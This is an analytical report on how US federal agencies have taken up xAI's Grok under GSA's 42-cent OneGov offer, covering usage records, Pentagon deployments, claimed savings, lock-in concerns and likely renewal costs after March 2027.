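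The count of three may be slightly low. Reuters found three references to Grok in the part of the inventory that covers more ambitious projects, all to limited tests at Lawrence Livermore and the Election Assistance Commission. It also described simpler uses of Grok at two other agencies, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). If the three do not include these simpler uses, the total is at least five, which is still about 1 per cent of the uses that name a vendor.

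Part of OpenAI's lead comes from Reuters counting Microsoft Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models and which many agencies can add to office software they already have. Gemini and Claude are fairer comparisons for Grok, and both were still far ahead of it.

Agencies also had little time to order Grok, authorise it and enter it in their 2025 inventories, because the 42-cent offer was only about three months old at the end of that year. An inventory for 2026 would be a much better test of the offer.

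The records have other gaps. Many entries leave the vendor blank, agencies disagree about what counts as a use, and most national security work is missing. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies that reported in 2025, up from 21 in 2023, but only 11 of the 41 were small. The number of entries is also a poor measure of scale, since one entry might describe a chatbot for a whole department or a tool for two people. Still, Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studies federal AI, told Reuters that no other inventory outside the military and intelligence agencies is as comprehensive.

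### What civilian staff do with Grok

HHS and OPM come closest to regular use. Reuters reported that staff there used Grok for tasks such as writing first drafts of documents and social media posts. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) adds that HHS used it to schedule and manage those posts and to prepare communication materials and briefings. OPM told Reuters that its most commonly used AI tool was Copilot.

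The two pilots are also modest. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons and science laboratory, was trying Grok as a general chatbot for basic tasks such as answering questions. The Election Assistance Commission, a small agency that supports state and local election officials, said in May that its evaluation was "ongoing".

As described, none of these uses involves deciding anyone's benefits or legal rights, so they probably fall outside the strict rules for high-impact AI. That would make them the easiest way for an agency to start. The published accounts do not show whether any of the four agencies ordered the 42-cent subscription or got access to Grok another way.

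### Energy, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs

Lawrence Livermore uses Grok, but the Energy Department, which the lab belongs to, may not offer it more widely. The department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, told FedScoop that it was "not probably going to add Grok at this point" to Joulix, its own suite of AI tools, because she had not seen much demand for it.

Energy is willing to use AI. It was adding other models to Joulix, and it expects the suite and an internal data platform called Quanta to together save $74 million a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects $74M in annual savings from new AI and data tools* (2026). Zimmer explained that she could sign an agreement with every vendor, but "nobody’s going to use all of them". She also mentioned weak demand for Perplexity, which is well ahead of Grok in federal security certification. Certification alone evidently does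 not make staff want a product.

The Department of Agriculture has a stronger formal tie to Grok because it sponsors xAI's application for FedRAMP High. It told Reuters it was "proud to sponsor Grok" but did not answer a question about how often its staff used the chatbot. Three of its IT professionals said they knew of no use. Neither their accounts nor the sponsorship is enough to establish how much the department uses Grok.

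In April 2026, xAI lost a bid to build a product based on Grok for the Department of Veterans Affairs, a more ambitious sale than the 42-cent subscription. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. The department did not directly address questions about its use of Grok. The lost bid does not prevent the department from ordering the subscription.

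Staff can also use Grok without their agency placing an order. Reuters had earlier reported that Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok although the department had not approved it. Such use would probably not appear in an inventory.

### Why civilian demand is low

Vineet Jain, who runs the business software company Egnyte, told Reuters that the low federal use suggests Grok "lacks the security rigor required at the federal level". The inventory doesn't show this, because it records which tools agencies use, not why they didn't choose others. Security and safety doubts did keep Grok off GSA's USAi platform, where many staff might have tried it. But the only chief information officer to explain her decision publicly cited demand.

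Private companies also make little use of Grok. Netskope, which monitors how its corporate customers connect to AI services, told Reuters that the share of their users on Grok had fallen from a peak of 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Grok's users spent less than half as much time on it as ChatGPT's users spent on ChatGPT. Businesses do not need FedRAMP authorisation to buy a chatbot, so the federal security process cannot fully explain Grok's low use.

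A simpler explanation is that most agencies already had an assistant by the time Grok arrived. Rivals also charged a dollar or less, so Grok's price of 42 cents gave agencies no reason to switch. Better performance on some task would have mattered more, but the few officials and insiders who have spoken about Grok did not describe such an advantage in ordinary office work. Most of this evidence predates Grok 4.6 and 4.7, and opinions may have changed.

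### Grok on websites for the public

In February 2026 the administration's website for its new dietary guidelines, realfood.gov, invited visitors to "use Grok to get real answers about real food". The link led to grok.com, the consumer version of the chatbot. After Nextgov/FCW asked about it, the site's operators replaced "Grok" with "AI" but kept the link.

A White House official told Nextgov/FCW that this was the public version of Grok, "which is also an approved government tool". The official conflated the consumer and government versions. xAI trains its models on conversations with the consumer version unless users opt out or switch to a private mode, but it does not train them on government customers' data. Visitors could ask only a few questions before having to sign up. Donald Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, objected that the arrangement "trades on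 public trust in the government" to win users for Musk.

The White House, HHS and the Department of Agriculture did not say whether the link was part of a contract. Realfood.gov therefore fits none of the four levels. The link was closer to a referral or an advertisement than to an agency's use of Grok.

Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, told The Wall Street Journal and CNBC that America.gov uses both Grok and Gemini. Scribner (2026) notes in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the site does not prominently identify its models. Trump launched it on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. Its chatbot answers questions using about 29,000 government websites and links to its sources. GSA operates the site. The National Design Studio, a White House team that Gebbia leads and that also built realfood.gov, designed and built it.

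Gebbia is in a position to know, so the claim is probably right. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its part in a blog post. But Gebbia's published remarks do not explain how the two models divide the work. Grok might answer half the questions, or it might only sort them, check Gemini's answers or serve as a backup if Gemini fails.

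This uncertainty makes it hard to judge Grok by the site's performance. On the first day, the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to have changed the result. Before Trump had finished his launch speech, the site had begun refusing "political questions". Outsiders cannot tell which model wrote the election answer, or whether the refusals came from a model or a filter the site's operators added.

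GSA kept Grok off USAi, which is only for federal employees, but now runs America.gov, a site for the whole public that relies partly on Grok. The two decisions are compatible if GSA has given the model strict instructions and limited it to official sources, but the agency has not published an evaluation that would let anyone check.

The 42-cent offer probably does not cover America.gov, because GSA describes it as access for an agency's employees. For now the site only provides information and does not require an account. It is due to handle forms, applications and renewals by early 2027, and Trump has given OMB 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their services. A wrong answer would do more damage then, especially if people relied on it when applying for benefits.

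### The Pentagon's contract and classified work

The Defense Department has its own agreements with xAI, and little of its use of Grok appears in the civilian records. The Government Accountability Office notes that the department is exempt from some requirements to report AI uses publicly.

The Defense Department's first agreement with xAI was a contract worth up to $200 million, which its Chief Digital and AI Office announced on 14 July 2025, ten weeks before the GSA agreement. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that xAI and three rivals with matching contracts were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a series of steps towards a goal, for national security missions that the department did not name. The contract's ceiling does not show how much the department has paid xAI or whether military personnel were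 using Grok.

In February 2026, the department went further and agreed to allow Grok in classified settings. The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI had accepted the condition on lawful uses that Anthropic refused. Until then, the military had relied on Claude, which many in the industry considered more reliable than Grok. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the department's AI strategy, told the newspaper he did not believe Grok and Claude were "peers in performance" across the capabilities that mattered to the department. That suggests xAI's willingness to accept the terms mattered at least as much as Grok's quality.

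According to Reuters, xAI was one of seven companies deploying AI on the department's classified networks by May, so its access was no longer unusual. The tasks Grok performs there are not public.

### The launch on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. According to Analytics Insight's *Pentagon Adds xAI’s Grok Chatbot to GenAI.mil AI Platform for Defense Use*, Grok's addition was announced on 22 December, with a first deployment planned for early 2026. In late February a Pentagon spokesman was still promising Grok "in the very near future".

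Pentagon staff got access to Grok on 31 August 2026, more than eight months after the announcement. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* cites officials confirming the launch but does not explain the delay. ChatGPT arrived on the same day, so the delay may have had nothing to do with Grok.

The version on the platform is called "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", after SpaceX's brand for government and military services. It is cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Users can choose between faster answers and longer reasoning, keep files together in projects, and save instructions as reusable "playbooks". The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, suggested using it to manage supply chains and to do market research for purchasing staff.

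The department also announced that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users. That figure counts everyone who had joined the platform since December, when Gemini was the only one of the three models there. It is evidence that military staff will use a chatbot if their employer provides one, but the number who have since tried Grok is unknown.

A Pentagon source told Reuters in May that many staff preferred competitors' tools. The source said that engineers at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used Gemini for analysis and favoured Claude for coding, writing and research, while Grok was "just not the best model out there". This is one person's account from before the launch, and most of it concerns technical specialists. Staff who want help with simpler tasks, such as filling in a travel form, may be less particular about which model they use.

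### Does GenAI.mil use the 42-cent offer?

The Pentagon's use of Grok on GenAI.mil does not appear to come through the GSA agreement. In December 2025, Fox News quoted the department's announcement that it had "officially entered into an agreement with xAI" for the platform. The department probably would not have needed a new agreement to order a subscription that GSA had put on sale three months earlier. The security level also suggests this, because GSA describes versions of Grok that match the Pentagon's Impact Levels as paid upgrades from the 42-cent product.

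The Pentagon may be paying for Grok through the July 2025 contract, but this is an inference, because the department did not name a contract when it announced the launch. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions the contracts worth up to $200 million as background to the launch and does not mention the GSA offer. Either way, the Pentagon's 3 million potential users are not evidence that agencies have taken up GSA's offer.

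### What the public record leaves out

The number of agencies that have ordered Grok for 42 cents is not public. Federal spending data probably don't show it, because agencies generally have to report individual purchases to the government's contract database only if they exceed the micro-purchase threshold. An order large enough to appear might list Carahsoft as the seller without mentioning Grok. Paid upgrades would be easier to find because they cost more.

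GSA should know how many orders agencies have placed for Grok, because companies with schedule contracts must report their sales to it. GSA could publish the number from Carahsoft's reports without asking every agency.

xAI and the agencies could count Grok's active users and requests, but no such figures are public. Sales figures would not show how many people use Grok, since an agency with 50,000 accounts might have 50,000 daily users or 50.

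Even less is known about what xAI's engineers have done. In a statement that GSA published, xAI cofounder Ross Nordeen promised that they would work "hand in glove with the entire government", but the public accounts of Grok's deployments do not mention them. They may have helped with the pilots, worked mainly for the Pentagon or had very little to do. An agency considering Grok partly for their help should ask GSA which agencies the engineers have helped and what they built.

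## What the 42-cent price means and what follows it

The 42-cent price is too small to reflect what Grok costs to supply or what it is worth to the buyer, so an agency cannot tell from it what Grok will cost after 14 March 2027. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Roytburg summarises, Musk picked the number as a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic novel in which a computer gives 42 as the answer to the ultimate question of life.

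### What kind of price is this?

The reseller Carahsoft advertises the offer as a 99 per cent discount, but an ordinary discount still leaves the seller with meaningful revenue. Adobe sells document software to agencies at 70 per cent off under OneGov, so it would collect $300,000 on an order with a list price of $1 million. xAI would collect 42 cents on an order of any size.

An agency that pays 42 cents has a contract and can hold the supplier to its terms, whereas the giver of a gift would owe the agency nothing further.

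The closest comparison is a sale below cost to win later business, as when a company sells a printer at a loss because it expects to profit from the ink. Under federal purchasing rules, a supplier is "buying-in" when it bids less than it expects to spend and plans to recover the loss later through contract changes or overpriced follow-on work. Suppliers may bid low, but contracting officers must stop them from recovering their losses in this way.

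The Grok offer matches part of that definition. xAI promised engineers as well as software, and 42 cents would not cover a minute of an engineer's pay. xAI evidently hopes for later sales, because the offer includes a path to paid subscriptions. The later price is not public, so nobody outside the companies and GSA can say whether xAI plans to overcharge. xAI may also have wanted publicity, or the standing that comes with federal customers.

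### The 2025 offers compared

GSA announced the xAI agreement as its "lowest price and longest duration to date". The price was the lowest only among companies that charged, because Meta had made its Llama models available for free three days earlier. Perplexity later undercut xAI by offering 25 cents.

| Company | Product | Price | What one payment covers | Original term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | An agency | One year |
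| Anthropic | Claude | $1 | An agency or a single user, depending on the source | One year |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | An agency | One year |
| xAI | Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 | A department, agency or bureau | 18 months, to March 2027 |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 | An agency | To March 2027 |
| Meta | Llama | Free | Not applicable, since the models are open | Not a subscription |

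Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's $1 price was per agency or per user. GSA's August 2025 announcement mentioned "a nominal fee of $1" without a unit. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) gave both companies' price as $1 a year per agency. A year later, GSA listed ChatGPT at $1 per agency but Claude at $1 per user, and Wilkinson also reported Claude's price as per user. It is unclear whether the terms changed or the early reports were imprecise.

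An agency with 10,000 employees would pay either $1 or $10,000 for Claude, and both amounts are nominal. Commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to a complaint described in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025). At $20, the same agency would pay $2.4 million a year.

Microsoft instead included its Copilot assistant free for the first year in a package of discounts on software that agencies pay for. This is closer to an ordinary discount, since Microsoft still earns money from the package.

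### May an agency accept services this cheap?

Two federal limits on free help could in principle apply to Grok. The Antideficiency Act, which stops officials from spending money that Congress has not approved, also bars them from accepting "voluntary services", except in emergencies or where another law allows it. Congress wanted to stop people from working for an agency unpaid and then billing it. Agencies also generally need permission from Congress to keep gifts, because outside money or goods would let them exceed the budgets Congress sets.

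Neither limit is likely to prevent an agency from ordering Grok. A very low price does not normally make a contract a gift, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has long held that the ban on voluntary services does not cover a supplier who agrees in advance, in writing, not to ask for payment. xAI's position is stronger than that supplier's, because the agency pays the agreed price from its own budget and owes nothing more for what the order covers.

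An agency should take more care with xAI's engineers, because the published terms do not define what help they will provide. If the engineers did work outside the order, the agency could be accepting services that no contract covers. It can avoid this by describing their tasks in the order.

Ethics rules also restrict gifts to individual officials, but they do not prevent this arrangement, because an account that an agency buys for its employees to use at work is not a personal gift.

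### What agencies gain from a nominal price

GSA's main defence of these prices is that they let agencies try a product before choosing it. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing division, said agencies had wanted to test new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". An agency can't easily predict how useful a chatbot will be to its staff. If it had to commit millions of dollars before finding out, it might buy the wrong product or nothing at all. A nominal price lets it see how employees use the chatbot and negotiate later with that knowledge.

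Some officials say this has worked. Geoffrey Sage, who works in NASA's procurement office, said OneGov had been "tremendous in order to really prove value", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's Office of IT Products, told the same forum that some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

The case is weaker for Grok, because an agency learns from a trial only if people use the product. Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders across all of OneGov's AI products. If 120 agencies had ordered Grok, xAI would have received $50.40. Few civilian uses of Grok are known, which suggests that most agencies have learned little about it from the offer.

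A trial also costs an agency more than the 42-cent price. If 10,000 employees each spend an hour learning to use Grok, and their time costs $50 an hour, the agency has spent $500,000 before anyone does useful work with it. The agency must also pay for a security review.

The seller also learns from the trial. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected companies to set renewal prices by analysing use during the promotional period. He welcomed this as "fact-based pricing" and hoped suppliers would show what their services cost to run. But the usage data also shows suppliers which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

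### The $1.4 billion savings claim

GSA says OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements. In its September 2026 announcement of a new deal with OpenAI, GSA said the AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The AI savings work out to about $400 per employee.

A spokesperson explained how GSA calculates its savings in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). The agency multiplies the difference between the commercial list price and the price paid by the quantity bought. Where it lacks transaction data, it adds savings that vendors report.

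The result is close to the list price of one licence per employee. Grok's list price is $360 a year, and the commercial range of $20 to $35 a month comes to $240 to $420 a year. Judging from the total, GSA appears to have counted roughly one full-price annual licence for everyone who gained access, but it has not published the calculation.

Agencies would almost certainly have spent far less than that. Few would have bought a licence for every employee at full price, since many employees have no regular use for a chatbot and large customers normally negotiate. OpenAI said it had over 1 million government users, including those in state and local governments. Even if all of them were federal, most of the 3.5 million employees with access to some AI tool were not using ChatGPT. An agency that ordered ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could also appear to have saved three times, though it would otherwise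 probably have paid for only one.

A 42-cent order covers unlimited seats, so any estimate of the savings depends on how many licences the order is assumed to replace. For an agency with 10,000 employees, licences for everyone would cost $5.4 million at list price over 18 months. If only 500 employees used Grok, licences for them would have cost $270,000. If the agency would never have bought Grok, it has saved nothing, although it may have gained something useful for 42 cents.

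Some of the savings are real, because some agencies would have paid for AI assistants anyway. Suppose that without OneGov they had bought licences for a fifth of these employees at half the list price. The saving would then be a tenth of GSA's figure, or $140 million. This is only an illustration, but the saving depends heavily on how many licences agencies would otherwise have bought and at what price.

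GSA officials have described the savings as largely "cost avoidance", MeriTalk reported when the total stood at $800 million. Cost avoidance is money that an agency might otherwise have spent, whereas a saving in the stricter sense reduces what it actually spends. GSA and GAO have disagreed about this distinction in another programme, the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to old computer systems. Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026) reports that GAO counted about $13.5 million in savings from the fund's projects through June 2025. GSA's head objected that GAO had understated the benefit by separating savings from avoided costs.

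GSA's inspector general planned to audit whether GSA "accurately calculates reported savings estimates" for OneGov. MeriTalk reported that the audit was among the priorities for fiscal 2026. Until auditors publish their findings, the $1.4 billion is best read as the list value of the access agencies received.

### Does cheap entry lock agencies in?

Critics argue that agencies will face higher costs later because the low price encourages them to rely on one chatbot. Employees learn how to phrase requests to it and store their projects in it, while programmers connect it to the agency's data. Because the product costs almost nothing, managers have little reason to limit this reliance or keep an alternative ready.

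Those habits make it hard to leave. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman distinguishes this from technical lock-in, where a customer cannot move its data or software. She thinks behaviour is the stronger force, because "most people just stay with whatever it is". Taking a tool away also has risks. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved.

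An agency will stay with a supplier as long as staying costs less than leaving. If a rival charges $2 million a year and switching would cost $1 million in retraining and new connections, the current supplier could charge almost $3 million in the first year and still be the cheaper choice. That extra charge would be harder to sustain over several years, because the agency would pay the switching costs only once. Tillipman concludes that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal" and advises them to secure terms early.

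The argument is reasonable for a product that a whole workforce uses every day, but much weaker for Grok in civilian agencies, where few people appear to depend on it. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft emails can switch to another in an afternoon. Several agencies dropped Claude within days of the president's order in February 2026, so agencies can leave a product, though doing so may be disruptive.

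xAI's engineers are the part of the offer most likely to create dependence. If they connect Grok to an agency's case files and build a process around it, the agency would have to pay someone to rebuild that work for another model. The more useful their help is, the harder it becomes to leave. An agency can reduce the problem by asking them to build connections that work with any model.

GSA replies that agencies can always choose another product. It tells buyers that OneGov does not create lock-in and that competition continues among manufacturers, among the firms that install their products, and for each order. Roytburg reports that GSA also kept the deals short to stop one model from dominating.

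A short term gives employees less time to become dependent, but it also brings the new price sooner. Grok's term was the longest of the original deals, and GSA has sometimes argued for longer ones. In September 2025, its officials said they were trying to extend the agreements so that agencies would not see manufacturers "creep within their infrastructure", MeriTalk reported. They seem to have had the same worry about dependence but concluded that it called for longer deals.

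The stronger part of GSA's reply is that agencies have several suppliers. xAI cannot charge much more than its rivals if an agency's staff already know how to use a rival's product. Agencies would be better protected if they could reach every model through one platform and switch between them. USAi was designed for this, but GSA has not announced that Grok is available there.

Ask Sage, a company that sells its own AI platform to the government, filed a protest with GAO in August 2025, arguing that the $1 offer for Claude was out of line with commercial practice and risked locking agencies in. GAO, which also decides disputes over federal contracts, dismissed the protest in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) without considering either argument. GSA had made the offer by changing the price list in Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO does not generally review such changes. Ask Sage also sold its products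 through Carahsoft, and GAO held that a mere supplier to the contract holder could not challenge the contract's scope.

GSA also offers Grok through a Carahsoft schedule contract, so a similar protest would probably fail. The decision leaves the legality of nominal prices unsettled and leaves xAI's competitors with no easy way to get GAO to examine those prices.

### What replaced the first offers

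The other suppliers' renewals are the best available evidence of what may happen to Grok.

| Product | When the free or nominal price ended | Current price | Current price lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 September 2026 | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude | End of October 2026, after a one-month extension | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini | Has not ended | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027 |
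| USAi | Around the start of September 2026 | Platform fee plus usage costs | No published end date |

OpenAI was the first to end its $1 price. Agencies now pay per token, with no minimum order and no charge for access to the platform. According to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), OpenAI also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. Anthropic's new agreement also has no minimum purchase.

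These terms partly support both the critics and GSA. The nominal price did not last, and an agency that paid $1 for ChatGPT can now run up a bill of any size. But that alone does not prove lock-in, because any trial price ends eventually. If agencies had been locked in, the companies could have charged them at least the commercial price, but they instead gave them discounts of 40 or 50 per cent.

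Because the discounts are percentages, however, agencies would pay more if the companies raised their list prices, and GSA's public summaries do not mention a cap on those prices. The agreements also last more than two years, which gives employees much longer to form habits than the original offers did. The end of 2028 will therefore be a harder test of the lock-in argument than the autumn of 2026.

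Google has kept its nominal price, at least for now, by extending the offer in September and again in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). This supports GSA's claim about competition, since an agency that dislikes its ChatGPT bill can still get Gemini for 47 cents. But extensions of only a few months make it hard for agencies to plan their budgets.

Agencies also had poor notice of the new terms. Before the renewals, Carahsoft told customers that they would have to renew Gemini at a per-user price and that ChatGPT's price would depend on the number of users. Google then extended its old price, and OpenAI switched to charging by token. Carahsoft's terms for Grok do not include a renewal price.

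The new USAi fees are also hard to budget for, because GSA had given no figures when Will reported the change and its purchasing page still has none. The usage charge presumably passes on what the model companies bill. GSA's Ryan Palmer said the agency was still focused on "passing on those OneGov savings", according to Bracken.

The Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft, warned in September that agencies might drop useful tools because nobody had budgeted for them. In Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026), the group asks the government to publish a list of the offers with their end dates and expected price rises. It also recommends buying through platforms that carry many models, to reduce dependence on any one of them. Several of its members sell such platforms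 and would benefit from this advice, but publishing the prices would help any buyer.

### A bill for 10,000 employees

Suppose xAI follows OpenAI and starts charging a 10,000-person agency by the token. The published terms of the 42-cent offer do not include a token price, so this example uses a round figure of $5 per million tokens. It is not a quote from xAI. The other assumptions are:

- Half of the employees use Grok regularly, which is generous given what is known about its use so far.
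- Each of them makes 20 requests a day on 200 days a year.
- A request uses 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, counting the question, any attached text and the answer.

Five thousand people would make 20 million requests a year and use 40 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the agency would pay $200,000, or $100,000 with a discount like OpenAI's.

The bill would rise quickly if staff started using AI agents, which read large amounts of text as they work. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) reports an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a simple chatbot query. The table applies those multiples to the same 20 million requests and adds the cost of buying everyone a licence.

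| How the agency uses or buys Grok | Tokens a year | Cost at full price | Cost at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | 40 billion | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Agents, at 5 times the tokens | 200 billion | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Agents, at 30 times the tokens | 1.2 trillion | $6 million | $3 million |
| A $360 licence for all 10,000 employees | Not billed by the token | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |

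Whether an agency renews at a price per user or per token could therefore matter more than the size of the discount. At the assumed price, $360 would buy 72 million tokens, enough for 180 ordinary requests every working day. Almost nobody uses a chatbot that much, so an agency with ordinary users would spend far less if it paid by the token. An agency that ran AI agents all day might prefer a fixed price per user, if xAI offered one without strict limits on use.

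Paying by the token also makes a budget harder to set. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that "a small group of power users" can account for much of the cost, as Wilkinson reported. If 100 programmers in this agency each ran agents that used 10 million tokens a day, they would add $1 million a year at full price, five times what the agency would pay for its 5,000 chatbot users.

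Falling prices may offset some of this. Blake reports McKinsey's estimate that the cost of a given level of AI capability has dropped roughly tenfold a year, although businesses' total bills have risen because they use much more. An agency cannot assume that its supplier will pass on the lower costs, or that employees will be content with last year's model. It should set spending limits before it gives AI agents to its staff.

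### After 14 March 2027

The price list that GSA updated on 25 November 2026 shows Grok at 42 cents until March 2027 and gives no price after that. Smeltzer has said prices for OneGov's AI products will "eventually increase", but she was speaking about the programme as a whole.

A token discount will probably come next. GSA called OpenAI's agreement the first in the next phase of its AI strategy and invited other companies to make similar offers. xAI could also extend the 42-cent price, as Google did with its own. It has good reason to, because it has few known civilian users and would probably lose many of them if it began charging $360 each. GSA might also decide that Grok is not worth renewing. Smeltzer said the agency considers "what may not have taken flight so much" in its negotiations.

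xAI will not be alone in choosing a new price that month. Google's current offer ends two weeks before Grok's, and Perplexity's ends on 31 March. If none of the three is extended, the last nominal prices on GSA's list will disappear within about a month, and with them the cheapest alternatives for an agency that does not want to pay for Grok.

Agencies may learn the new price very late. GSA announced OpenAI's terms 20 days before the old offer ended and Anthropic's with a few days left. It posted the second extension of Google's offer two days after the offer had expired. An agency that waits for an announcement about Grok could have less than a week to find the money or move its staff to another product.

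The cost would also fall in a budget year that has already begun. Fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027, about six and a half months after the 42-cent price expires. On the assumptions above, the agency with 5,000 chatbot users would need roughly $110,000 for that period at full price. If only a few dozen people use Grok, the agency can let the subscription lapse and lose little. If it has let xAI's engineers build Grok into its daily work, it should ask Carahsoft for a written price now, while there is still time to move that work elsewhere before March.
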